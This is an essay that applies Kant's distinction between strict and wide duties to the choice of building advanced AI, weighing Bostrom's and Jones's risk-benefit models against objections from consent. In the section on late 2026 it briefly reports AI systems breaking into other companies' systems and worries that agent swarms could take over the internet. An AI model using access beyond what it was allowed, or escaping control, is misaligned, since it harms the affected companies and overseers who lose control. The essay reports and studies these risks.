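# The strict duty not to use people and the wide duty to deliver the benefits of AI

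## The strict duty, the wide duty and the choice about advanced AI

Kantian ethics is the tradition in moral philosophy that began with Immanuel Kant (1724–1804). Kantians judge an action by the principle on which a person acts, not by how much good comes of it. They also divide duties into strict and wide ones. A strict duty, which Kant calls a perfect duty, requires a person to do or omit a specific kind of act, such as keeping a promise or repaying a debt. A wide duty, or imperfect duty, requires a person to adopt an end, such as the happiness of others, but leaves them much freedom to decide how, when and for whom to act on it.

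Supporters of building advanced AI tend to appeal to the wide duty to help people, pointing to cures, longer lives and abundance. Opponents tend to appeal to the strict duty not to use people. They object that nobody may expose everyone else to a chance of catastrophe, however much it might help.

### The formula of humanity

Kant derives both kinds of duty from a single principle, which he words in several ways in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). The most relevant wording is the formula of humanity, which directs each person to use humanity, in themselves and in everyone else, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". "Humanity" here means the capacity to set ends for oneself and to find means to them. Kant holds that persons, unlike things, have worth whether or not anybody wants or needs them, and he concludes that this limits what anyone may do to them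 in pursuit of a goal.

The word "merely" matters because people use one another constantly and mostly do no wrong by it. The philosopher Pauline Kleingeld (2020), in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’*, takes an example from Kant's lectures: a householder uses a mason to get a house, and the mason uses the householder to get money. Kant forbids using a person in a way that denies them the standing of an end in themselves. Slavery and dangerous medical experiments on people without their knowledge are clear cases.

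The formula forbids using persons merely as means, and it also requires us to further their ends. Kant grants that humanity could survive if nobody helped anybody, so long as nobody deliberately took away from anyone's happiness either. He thinks this falls short, because if I really regard another person as an end, that person's ends "must as far as possible also be my ends".

### The false promise and the refusal to help

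Kant illustrates the strict duty with a man who needs to borrow money. The man knows he cannot repay it, and that nobody will lend to him unless he promises to repay by a fixed date. He considers promising anyway. Kant argues that the man's principle of action (his "maxim") could not hold as a law for everyone. If everybody in distress promised whatever was convenient, nobody would believe such promises, and they would no longer secure loans.

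The formula of humanity leads to the same conclusion for a different reason. The lender cannot agree to what the borrower is really doing, since the borrower is hiding it from him. On the usual reading, which Richard McCarty explains in *About the Groundwork*, the borrower succeeds only by giving the lender a false belief, and so he uses the lender's ability to form beliefs merely as a means. Kant adds that attacks on other people's freedom and property show the same wrong even more clearly.

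To illustrate the wide duty, Kant imagines a man who is doing well and sees others struggling with hardships he could relieve. The man won't take anything from them, but he doesn't want to contribute either. Kant concedes that a world full of such people could exist, and might even go better than one in which everyone talks warmly about sympathy and then cheats. But the man cannot consistently *will* such a world, because he will sometimes need help himself and would have left himself no hope of getting it. Although he doesn't use anyone, he is at fault because he doesn't make other people's ends his own.

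Kant sorts the duties by these two kinds of failure. The duty is strict if we cannot even conceive of the maxim as a universal law, and wide if we can conceive of it as one but cannot will it. In a footnote he also defines a perfect duty as one that "permits no exception to the advantage of inclination" (inclination is his word for desire).

That footnote seems to imply that a person may skip an imperfect duty when they don't feel like it, which would make it a strange duty. McCarty (2014), in *Perfect and Imperfect Duties*, answers that a wide duty is a duty to have an end, which doesn't require doing everything possible for that end. Someone who resolves never to help anyone violates the duty to help others, but someone who helps some people at some times does not. Kant's readers disagree about how much latitude this leaves.

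### More than one way to draw the line

In the *Groundwork* footnote, Kant also says that he is reserving the proper division of duties for a later book. That book, *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), added further criteria. The lexicon entry *Perfect duties (volkommene Pflichten)* collects nine contrasts from across his works. Perfect duties concern acts, while imperfect duties concern ends. Keeping a perfect duty earns no merit, and breaking it is culpable. Fulfilling an imperfect duty is meritorious, and failing to do so on a given occasion is only a deficiency, though a settled policy of never doing so would be culpable.

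These contrasts usually coincide, but not always. An older tradition, which McCarty traces to Hugo Grotius and Samuel Pufendorf in the seventeenth century, distinguished perfect from imperfect duties by whether the law should enforce them. Citizens had perfect rights against interference with their lives and property, and the poor had imperfect rights to occasional help. Kant keeps part of this tradition by separating duties of right, which a state may enforce by coercion, from duties of virtue, which it may not. But he also recognises perfect duties to oneself, such as the duty not to commit suicide, and he does not think others may enforce these. Guyer (1998), in *Kant, Immanuel (1724–1804)*, concludes that only some of our perfect duties to other people are fit subjects for legislation.

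The choice about AI depends mostly on the contrast between acts and ends. If the proposal is a legal ban, enforceability also matters, because Kant held that a state may coerce people to prevent injury but not to make them generous.

### The choice as it stands in late 2026

Leading developers of AI now say openly that the technology could do catastrophic harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, holds that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and create a world of abundance. He also lists loss of control over AI systems and their misuse for bioterrorism among the risks, and calls on the industry to slow down. That July, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had announced that its AI had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's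 latest AI model* lists break-ins by the systems of Anthropic, Meta and Google that came to light between then and mid-September. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet. In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its strongest models, as Yicai reported in *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), and late that month it halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it was delaying pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of developing its next model, from November until January at the earliest; smaller-scale research continues, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The same day, OpenAI proposed an adjustable limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and said that it would rather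 never build superintelligence than build it and have humanity lose control over its own future.

None of this amounts to a general halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also rejects the idea that AI development carries a fixed probability of disaster, because the choices of developers and governments change the odds. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it.

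The moral question remains whichever of them is right. Amodei himself accepts that the risk will never be precisely zero, and most of the people who would bear it have had no say. But a very small chance of catastrophe may be morally different from a large one.

### The objection and the counter-argument

Catastrophic risk here means a chance that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers most or all people. The Kantian objection to building advanced AI is as follows.

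1. The strict duty not to treat persons merely as means covers exposing people to the catastrophic risk of advanced AI.
2. The benefits of advanced AI fall under a wide duty, the duty of beneficence, which is the duty to make the happiness of others one's own end and to act for it.
3. When a strict duty and a wide duty conflict, the strict duty prevails.
4. So the benefits of advanced AI cannot justify imposing the catastrophic risk.

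Unlike the more familiar complaint that the benefits are too small or too speculative, the Kantian objection can be raised even by someone who accepts that AI will deliver every promised cure. McCarty similarly says that making a lying promise to help someone in need would be contrary to duty. The claim that strict duties prevail over wide ones needs a defence, and it is far from obvious that they always do.

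The conclusion is also limited to rejecting one justification for building advanced AI, the argument from benefits. Others might remain, so it does not follow that nobody may build it. Amodei, for example, worries that authoritarian states will build AI first. That worry is about protecting people from harm rather than benefiting them, so a Kantian would have to assess it separately.

Supporters of building can answer in the same Kantian terms. Not building the technology, Amodei writes, "deprives humanity of benefits", and some of the people whom it deprives are dying. One can set out the counter-argument like this:

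1. A halt would leave some people to die of diseases that advanced AI would have cured.
2. Those who impose the halt accept these deaths in order to keep everyone else safe.
3. To sacrifice some people for the safety of others is to treat them merely as means.
4. So a halt breaks the same strict duty to which the objection appeals.

If this argument works, there would be a strict duty on each side, so the rule that strict duties override wide ones could no longer decide the matter. The problem is the step from sacrificing people to using them. Kant's comfortable man does wrong by refusing to help, but he does not use the people he refuses. Kleingeld makes the same point about someone who lets a stranger drown out of indifference, which is seriously wrong but is a different wrong from using the stranger.

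The patients in the counter-argument look similar. Their deaths do not make anyone safer, since a halt would protect people just as well if nobody were ill. The argument may have more force against a legal ban than against a developer's decision to pause its own work, because a ban would stop willing researchers from working on behalf of willing patients.

### Which strict duty is at stake

The same distinction opens the objection's first premise to serious dispute, because a developer may endanger people without using them. For example, a farmer who has never touched a computer may die along with everyone else if an AI system escapes human control, but the developer's plans did not depend on him. On Kleingeld's account, an agent uses another person only if, in the agent's own reasoning, that person serves the agent's ends. The agent uses them *merely* as a means if, in addition, the agent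 does not make this use conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on their genuine and actual consent. The farmer plays no part in the developer's reasoning, so the developer does not use him as a means at all.

Some of the people at risk do meet this condition. A company that released a poorly understood system to learn from whatever went wrong would be using the public as experimental subjects, probably without the kind of consent Kleingeld has in mind. But this applies only to some releases and some users, while the catastrophic risk falls on everybody.

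Other interpretations of Kant give other results. Kleingeld surveys four, and three of them bear directly on the farmer:

- Onora O'Neill asks whether the people whom an action affects could agree to the agent's maxim. The farmer is affected, and he might well be unable to agree to a maxim of gambling with his life, so the premise could stand.
- Christine Korsgaard asks whether the nature of the act makes consent impossible, as deception does. That would condemn a developer who hid the danger. It is less clear that it would condemn one who published it.
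- Derek Parfit asks whether people could *rationally* consent. Someone with a fatal illness might rationally accept a small risk of catastrophe for the sake of a cure, so here the objection could fail even for people whom the developer does use.

O'Neill's interpretation suits the objection best, but Kleingeld has a good reply to it. It would imply that the bystander uses the drowning stranger merely as a means, when the bystander does not use the stranger at all. I̶t̶

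 also sits badly with Kant's own treatment of the man who refuses to help.

The objection does not need the idea of use, however. A driver who speeds through a village for the thrill wrongs the villagers without using them. Kant's ethics allows for a strict duty of this sort. Guyer notes that Kant considers preventing injury to persons an obvious requirement of duty that needs no special discussion, and the lexicon entry counts the duty not to aggress against others among the perfect duties. The first premise can therefore be restated without changing the others: there is a strict duty not to endanger people without their agreement, and building advanced AI under a catastrophic risk breaks it.

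This version also has a difficulty, because a duty not to injure people does not by itself forbid putting them at risk, and a ban on every risk to which others have not agreed would rule out driving a car. The *Groundwork* gives little help. Kant mentions risk there only in passing, when he sets aside the case of someone who risks his life to preserve it, which is a risk to himself rather than to others.

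Supporters of the counter-argument would now have to show that a halt endangers the sick. The obvious reply is that the disease endangers them, and the halt fails to rescue them.

In both versions, a strict duty toward everyone who would bear the risk conflicts with a wide duty to help those who would benefit, and the argument can proceed without settling which strict duty it is. The choice matters mainly for people whom a developer endangers but does not use. The objection applies to them only if there is a strict duty against endangering people without their agreement, in addition to the one against using persons merely as means.

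## The case for building AI from the lives it could save

The benefits argument holds that cures, longer lives and abundance justify building advanced AI despite a catastrophic risk. Someone can raise the Kantian objection and still grant that AI will deliver every promised cure. Some supporters of the benefits argument have estimated how large the benefits could be. On one calculation, building advanced AI could raise the average life expectancy of people alive today even if it would very probably kill them all.

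Dario Amodei set out a developer's view of the benefits in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, describes the essay's central idea as a century's worth of scientific progress compressed into a decade. Amodei expects this progress to come from AI systems amounting to a "country of geniuses in a data center". He promises both cures and abundance. A cure removes a harm that somebody would otherwise suffer, while abundance makes people richer, including those who were already doing well. Both fall under the wide duty of beneficence, but they do not support the benefits argument equally well.

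### Forty years or 1,400

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most detailed version of the argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Superintelligence is, roughly, AI that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task. Bostrom has spent much of his career warning about human extinction, and Häggström writes that the paper was a bit of a shock to people who knew that work.

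Bostrom points out that doing without superintelligence isn't safe either. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, or some 62 million a year, and the rest of us will die within decades. He therefore asks which of two dangerous options, building superintelligence or doing without it, gives people now alive the longer life expectancy, and he deliberately leaves out future generations.

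Suppose first that the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Bostrom puts the average person's remaining life without superintelligence at 40 years, roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (about 73) and the median age (a little over 30). With superintelligence, he assumes that medicine could stop ageing, so that people of every age would die at the rate healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries do now, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, a person would live another 1,400 years on average (roughly 1/0.0007).

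The launch may go wrong, however. Let x be the probability that it immediately kills everyone. Each person then has a chance of 1 − x of getting the 1,400 years and otherwise gets nothing, so a launch raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) · 1400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below about 97%. At a 90% risk that everyone dies, for instance, life expectancy would still be 140 years.

Bostrom also gives a general condition, which allows for changes in how good life is as well as how long:

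x < 1 − (q₀ · m₁) / (q₁ · m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly risk of death before superintelligence, and m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch. The weights q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. Someone who faces a constant yearly risk m can expect to live 1/m more years, so a life without superintelligence is worth q₀/m₀ and a life after a successful launch is worth q₁/m₁. The condition follows from requiring (1 − x) · q₁/m₁ to exceed q₀/m₀. If m₀ is 1/40, m₁ is 1/1400 and the two weights are equal, the break-even risk is again 97%. If life after the launch is twice as good, it rises to 98.6%.

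Bostrom repeats the calculation with a much smaller gain to show that the argument doesn't depend on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, raising remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or one third. If life were also twice as good, the break-even risk would be two thirds.

Bostrom rejects reading these figures as levels of risk that people ought to accept. When a reader suggested this online, he replied that calling a 97% risk acceptable could be highly misleading. The model shows only that, under its assumptions, a launch raises life expectancy if the risk is below that level, and it leaves out much that matters. He tries to include some of this in his later models.

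### How long to wait

A patient might postpone a risky operation if surgeons were getting better at it. Developers could likewise hold back superintelligence while researchers made it safer, but people would go on dying of ordinary causes in the meantime. To weigh the two, Bostrom assumes that ordinary mortality stays constant until the launch and that safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed fraction every year. His formula for the best launch date then amounts to a simple rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to

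(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. At that point, another year of waiting would cost as much expected life through ordinary deaths as it would save by making the launch safer. If the risk is already lower than this, it is best to launch at once.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth every year. Then r is about 0.105 and the rule gives a threshold of about 19%, which the risk reaches after 9.4 years. So even launching on the best date for people now alive has nearly a one-in-five chance of killing them all. Oddly, it makes sense to accept more danger when researchers are worse at making AI safe. If the risk halves every year, the threshold is about 3%. If it falls by only 1% a year, the threshold is about 69%, because most people would die of old age before the launch became much safer.

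Bostrom then changes how the model values a year of life. He first applies a discount rate of 3% a year, so distant centuries lose most of their value. Next he assumes that life after the launch is twice as good as life before it, and finally he lets extra years count for less in a life that is already long. The table shows the best delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for a starting risk of 50%. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

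| Assumptions | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 9.4 years | Launch at once |
| 3% discount rate | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | Launch at once |
| Extra years count for less in a long life | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting matters more than the table suggests. In the simple choice between now and never, Bostrom's formulas imply that a 3% discount rate cuts the break-even risk from 97% to about 44%. That is still an enormous risk, but the most extreme figures depend on people caring as much about their lives in the thirty-first century as about next year.

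In the models so far, safety research also advances at a steady pace. Bostrom thinks it will go fastest just after developers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, but before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then study the actual system and use it to help them, instead of guessing from weaker ones. In one scenario, AGI is available immediately and the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first few months, 25% for the next year, and much more slowly after that. The best pause then lasts 1.3 years if the starting risk is 20%, and 6.3 years if it is 80%. If researchers can also test the system, it is better to launch or keep working depending on the results than to fix a date in advance.

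Bostrom summarizes his practical conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI and then be ready to slow down before they deploy it at full scale. He adds that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a real pause could go badly. For example, it might shift the work to less scrupulous developers or become a permanent ban.

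### Priority for the worse off

Many moral philosophers hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to somebody who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this view (prioritarianism) favours launching superintelligence earlier, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if it kills everyone and more to gain if it goes well. The old and the sick could also die before a launch becomes safer.

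Bostrom considers a reply he calls the "full cup", which holds that dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living far beyond seventy adds little. If so, the old have little to gain, the young have a normal lifespan to lose, and a later launch is better. He thinks this reply confuses age with the poor health and loneliness that now come with it, and that superintelligence might remove both problems. He also cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues, in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

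That is decent evidence that old people value staying alive. It doesn't show that they would risk everyone else's life for more of it, and Bostrom himself mentions an old person who would prefer a later date for a grandchild's sake. (He expects such concerns to cancel out roughly, since the young care about their grandparents too.)

A bigger problem is that the argument assumes the worst off would receive the benefits. In Bostrom's calculations, a successful launch gives everyone the longer life. One of his online readers doubted this, understandably, since existing medicine reaches people so unevenly. Bostrom leaves the question of which countries and people would benefit most outside the scope of his paper. But if treatments reached the rich first and the poor only decades later, the poor would bear the full risk for a smaller and later benefit, and the argument from priority would be much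 weaker.

### Cures against wealth

Bostrom's models are mostly about survival, so they say little about how much of the case rests on cures and how much on prosperity. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, separates the two. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but every year of using it also carries some chance of ending the world. Another year is worth the risk as long as

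δ · v(c) ≤ g

where δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate, and v(c) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. For the United States, Jones puts v(c) at about 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 on typical estimates and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. At a yearly risk of 1%, the cost is 6% and the gain is 10%, so society should use the AI. At 2%, the cost is 12% and society should shut it down immediately. Jones says openly that he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

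As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them, and at some point further growth no longer justifies the risk of extinction. When that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, Jones finds that society should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would grow 55-fold, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. But economists often assume that extra consumption loses its value faster, so that no amount can raise wellbeing above a certain ceiling. On one standard version of that assumption, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%.

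Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk when society adopts the AI, and it also lets the AI reduce mortality. The next table shows the largest risk worth taking. The two columns differ in risk aversion, which here measures how fast extra consumption loses value.

| What AI delivers | Risk aversion of 2 | Risk aversion of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 4.9% | 1.9% |
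| Infinite consumption at once | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the mortality | 29.0% | 26.5% |

Wealth can raise wellbeing only up to a ceiling, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. But halving mortality, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200, justifies a risk of more than 25%. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units", so the gain from longer lives doesn't shrink as people get richer.

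On these assumptions, nearly all of the case for a large gamble comes from the cures. An argument for building AI that relies mainly on economic growth is much weaker, even if relieving harm matters no more morally than adding wealth.

Jones's model does not let society reduce the risk by waiting, though he notes that waiting might be the better choice. Tom Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to cover optimal pauses. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code. In the corrected version, some pause is best for certain settings.

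### Doubts about the estimates

Both Bostrom and Jones credit AI with gains in lifespan that might come without it. Several readers objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely ordinary medicine is to extend lives over the next few decades. He does test, in a side calculation, what happens if mortality falls before the launch, and he accepts that an effective treatment for ageing could justify a much longer delay. But his headline figures assume that people would live only 40 more years without superintelligence. The objection seems right to me about the 97% figure.

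Another complaint is that the simple model has only two outcomes, a very long life and immediate death. One reader pointed out that AI might instead leave many people in permanent servitude to whoever controls it. Bostrom's formula could account for this with a lower q₁, but he always assumes that life after a successful launch is at least as good as life now. Someone who fears a long and miserable life more than an early death will find his break-even figures far too high.

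The omission of future generations drew the angriest responses. One critic compared it to reasoning on behalf of somebody who doesn't mind killing others to stay alive. Bostrom replied that he doesn't regard the interests of existing people as the whole of morality, and that he was working out what one part of a plausible moral view implies, as philosophers often do. He also argued that governments in practice come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. The critic agreed but said that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

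I think the critic has the stronger argument, but counting future people does not necessarily make the calculation more cautious. When Jones gives the future more weight, the risk worth taking for wealth alone falls towards zero. If AI also halves mortality, however, the risk worth taking rises above 90%, because all later generations would live longer too. In his simpler example, the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles their lifespans. Someone who adds up wellbeing across all generations would accept a 50% risk of extinction for that. The calculation is again weak in what it assumes about the alternative. Over thousands of years, people would surely have other chances to find the same treatments, and extinction would end those chances.

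Häggström doubts that the calculations reflect what living people want. He expects that ordinary people wouldn't accept a 95%, 20%, or even 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks they would find the question mad. He has no survey to support this, and people's first reaction to a strange question may not be their considered view. Still, a model that counts years of life doesn't measure whether people would risk their present lives for a chance of living much longer.

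Häggström also accuses Bostrom of confidently comparing superintelligence to life-saving surgery in the paper, while leaving himself free to tell critics that he was only exploring one perspective. When another reader predicted that people would quote the paper in this way, Bostrom conceded that it was plausible.

### Who chooses the operation

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who will probably die within months without a bypass operation. The operation might kill him, but if it succeeds he will gain many years in better health, so it can be reasonable for him to accept a high risk. Bostrom offers this analogy in place of Russian roulette, to which critics often liken AI development. Roulette players risk their lives for nothing, and Bostrom is right that the comparison leaves out what people stand to gain from AI.

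But unlike the heart patient, who chooses for himself, a developer who launches superintelligence chooses for everyone, including people who feel well and people who have never heard of the launch.

Their interests also differ, as Bostrom acknowledges. Suppose two people would each gain 20 years from a successful launch, but one has 5 years left without it and the other has 60. By Bostrom's method, the first should accept any risk below 80%, since 1 − 5/25 is 0.8, and the second should refuse any risk above 25%, since 1 − 60/80 is 0.25. At a risk of 50%, the first has good reason to want the launch and the second to refuse it. If this were surgery, each could decide separately, but nobody can launch superintelligence for only one of them.

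The formulas include the risk of catastrophe, the speed of safety research, death rates, the quality of life, and the weight of later years, but they have no term for who makes the decision or who has agreed to it. If the risks and benefits were the same, Bostrom's calculation would give the same result for a launch that most people voted for after a long public debate as for one that a company carried out in secret. Jones's would too, since he asks what a single planner would choose on everyone's behalf.

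Häggström makes this his main ethical complaint, and writes that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch superintelligence. He doesn't demand that everyone agree, because that would amount to a complete prohibition. When a reader made a similar complaint, Bostrom answered that the patient presumably does have the final say, and that an analysis of risks and benefits can inform a decision whoever ought to make it. He also expects the real decision to come from processes that are far from ideal.

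That is a fair defence of the analysis, but it limits how effective the benefits argument can be against the Kantian objection. Its effectiveness depends partly on how one reads Kant. On Derek Parfit's reading, the numbers are relevant because a large expected gain is a reason for people to consent, though the person with 60 years left might have no such reason. On Kleingeld's reading, an estimate of what that person stands to gain can't replace their actual agreement, just as good odds don't permit a surgeon to operate on an unwilling patient.

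Another of Bostrom's readers showed the same gap using a footnote in the paper, which lets the risk x stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. The simple model therefore gives the same score to two plans, one with a 97% chance that everybody dies and another in which somebody kills 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second plan monstrous. The reader added that the first is arguably worse, since it would probably leave no survivors to have children.

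Jones notices the same feature in his own model, in which a 10% chance of extinction counts the same as the certain death of 10% of the population. He grants that many people instinctively disagree, and that following their instincts could mean accepting less risk.

Bostrom replied to the reader that there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the outcomes are equally good. He added that the second plan would leave people with very unequal lives. A Kantian would welcome his first point, because it makes the rightness of an act depend on more than its expected results. But it assumes that a developer who launches a system with a known chance of killing everyone is merely allowing progress to continue.

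## What the duty to help others requires and what it leaves open

Bostrom and Jones estimate how much good advanced AI could do, but a large benefit doesn't by itself give anyone a duty to provide it. In Kant's ethics, such a duty would have to come from beneficence, which he discusses most fully in the Doctrine of Virtue, the second part of *The Metaphysics of Morals*.

### Why other people's happiness is a duty

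Kant argues for the duty in the introduction to the Doctrine of Virtue, available in English as *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*. He says that every action has an end and that nobody can have an end without choosing it. He then argues that some ends must be duties. If none were, every end would matter only as a means to some other end, and there could be no unconditional moral commands.

Kant identifies two ends that are also duties, one's own perfection and the happiness of others. One's own happiness can't be a duty because one already wants it. Another person's perfection can't be one's duty either, because it consists in that person setting their own ends by their own idea of duty, which nobody can do for them. So developers who hoped that AI would make humanity more virtuous could not appeal to beneficence as Kant understands it, although developers who hoped to cure a disease could.

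Kant argues that we must care about the happiness of others by building on the example of the comfortable man, who will sometimes need help himself. When we want such help, we treat our own happiness as something that others should care about. We can claim this only under a law that holds for everybody, so we must care about their happiness too. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* he adds that if a man openly declared that he would never help anyone, everyone else would be entitled to refuse to help him.

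A rich and self-reliant man might say he would gladly accept those terms. But no one can be sure of never needing help, and the clearest example is that anyone can fall ill. Someone who would want others to look for a treatment if he were ill can't consistently regard the search for treatments as none of his business.

Baron and Fahmy argue in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals* that the duty to help others extends beyond serious hardship. Kant often speaks of helping people "in need", but they point out that he also describes beneficence as making other people's ends one's own, and these include careers, personal commitments and hobbies. If they are right, the duty covers the abundance AI could bring as well as the cures, though Kant excludes help with immoral ends.

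### How much room the duty leaves

A tax law can require everyone to pay a certain sum by a certain date. Kant thinks that beneficence can't work like this, because it governs people's maxims and affects particular acts only through those. He infers that there must be latitude, since no law of this kind can fix exactly how we should act for the end or how much we should do. (Scholars call this passage 6:390, after the volume and page of the standard German edition.)

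The controversial part is the latitude about how much to do. At 6:393 Kant writes that I ought to sacrifice part of my own welfare for others without expecting anything back, and that nobody can set definite limits to the sacrifice. How far it should go depends largely on a person's true needs, which each person must judge for themselves. He does set one outer limit, because a maxim of promoting other people's happiness at the cost of one's own true needs would contradict itself if it became a universal law.

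Right after introducing latitude at 6:390, Kant warns that a wide duty gives no permission to make exceptions to the maxim, "but only the permission to limit one maxim of duty by another". In his example, love of one's parents limits love of one's neighbours in general. Readers disagree about whether this means that only another duty can excuse a person from helping.

Suppose the founder of an AI company has a research team free for a year. The team could adapt the company's existing models to look for new uses for approved drugs. It could make a video game, which everyone on the team would enjoy. Or it could start work on a far more powerful general system, which might one day cure many diseases but would add to the risk of catastrophe.

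The philosopher Thomas Hill gives the classic permissive reading. In a passage quoted in *Kant and Overdemandingness I* (Saunders, Slater and Sticker, 2024), he describes latitude as the freedom to help or not on a given occasion "as one pleases", provided that one is ready to help on some other occasions. On this reading, the founder may choose the video game as long as she is committed to helping people at other times. In *Kant on Imperfect Duties*, Galvin (2025) defends a similar view but adds that people can misjudge how much is enough. For example, he says that Elon Musk would hardly be acting beneficently if he gave five dollars to Oxfam.

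Stricter readers, called rigorists, hold that only another duty can justify passing up a chance to help. In an example from Kleingeld, a rigorist, which Galvin discusses, a student may put off helping others while she studies for her exams, because developing one's talents is also a duty, but she should stop studying to help an injured hiker. Vogt similarly argues that a person's own concerns, talents and aspirations limit what they must do for others only insofar as pursuing them is itself a duty. On this view, the founder can't choose the video game just because it would be fun. She might choose it to develop the team's talents, but otherwise she must help someone.

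The founder still doesn't have to build the powerful general system. Baron and Fahmy stress that rigorism doesn't require anyone to do as much good as possible. A person may choose the less helpful of two ways to help, so she could put the team on the drug search.

Jens Timmermann's version of rigorism comes closest to making it a duty to build the powerful system. He imagines someone who ought to give money and can choose between two effective charities, Oxfam and Brot für die Welt. The donor may pick either one, "but part with your money you must". The donor has this choice because the charities are equivalent means to the same end. If the powerful system would save vastly more lives than the drug search, the two projects wouldn't be equivalent, and the founder might lose her freedom to choose. But Timmermann requires people to pursue an obligatory end only when it is "otherwise permissible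 to do so". A supporter of building the system would therefore first have to show that imposing the catastrophic risk is permissible, which is the point in dispute.

It is hard to say which reading fits Kant better. Galvin takes the warning at 6:390 to mean that people who help less on some occasion must not abandon the end. Baron and Fahmy consider an older reading of this kind and find it implausible, because making an exception to a rule more naturally means departing from it while still holding it. They seem right about the warning, although they call the passage obscure and accept that rigorism isn't the only plausible reading.

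Galvin's best argument comes from comparing kindnesses with debts. If he owes Kleingeld five dollars, he can pay her in cash or by cheque, but he can't settle the debt with one dollar. If he wants to do her a kindness, he can choose both what to do and how much. The latitude rigorists allow is mostly a choice of means, which debts allow too, so they struggle to explain why Kant thinks wide duties have a special latitude. Galvin also cites a lecture in which Kant says that it would be a cruel restriction if commands and prohibitions settled every action, including what to eat. The evidence that is hardest for Galvin to explain is a draft of the Doctrine of Virtue, where Kant writes that a wide duty commands as much as is possible under the circumstances. Galvin replies that Kant left this out of the published book. The permissive reading seems to fit more of what Kant published, but Galvin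 doubts that anyone can settle the matter.

Neither reading gives the founder a method for comparing different ways of helping. Saunders and colleagues complain that Kant doesn't explain why love of one's parents may limit love of one's neighbours, or whether it may still do so when one could help a stranger greatly but one's parents only moderately. The founder has the same trouble comparing a modest, fairly likely benefit from the drug search with an enormous, speculative one from the powerful system. A formula like Bostrom's would give her an answer, but a Kantian would need a separate argument for using it.

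### What a benefactor may not do

Latitude is the freedom to choose among permissible ways of helping. Baron and Fahmy write that we can't treat others as mere means even to promote their happiness, and Kleingeld gives the example of a lie that would benefit someone. This doesn't settle whether a strict duty takes priority in every conflict, but many cases are easy. A developer who hid a failed safety test to get a cancer drug to patients a year sooner couldn't defend himself by saying that the duty of beneficence lets him choose how to help.

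Kant also holds that we can benefit people only according to their own concept of happiness, except for young children and people with severe mental illness. He imagines a landowner who uses his legal power over a serf to take away the serf's freedom, and then looks after him according to the landowner's own idea of what would make the serf happy. Kant suggests that even the greatest care would then not be beneficence. In the translation that Baron and Fahmy use, he rejects "forcing a gift" on someone. A benefactor may still refuse to give people something that he doubts will make them happy, unless they have a right to it.

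People may still sometimes help others without asking first. A passer-by who pulls an unconscious woman from a river can reasonably assume that she wants to live. Similarly, researchers needn't survey the sick before looking for cures, because nearly everyone wants to be well. Patients can also usually refuse a cure. Someone who thinks that 1,400 years of life would be a curse could decline the treatment for ageing.

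People would find it hard to refuse the abundance AI might bring. If AI did most of the world's work, a translator who loved her job might become richer but lose the job, and she couldn't get it back by returning the money. Earlier inventions also took away work that people loved, and their inventors didn't necessarily wrong everyone who preferred the old ways. But if the translator is worse off by her own idea of happiness, the developer can't claim to have benefited her, though he may have benefited other people.

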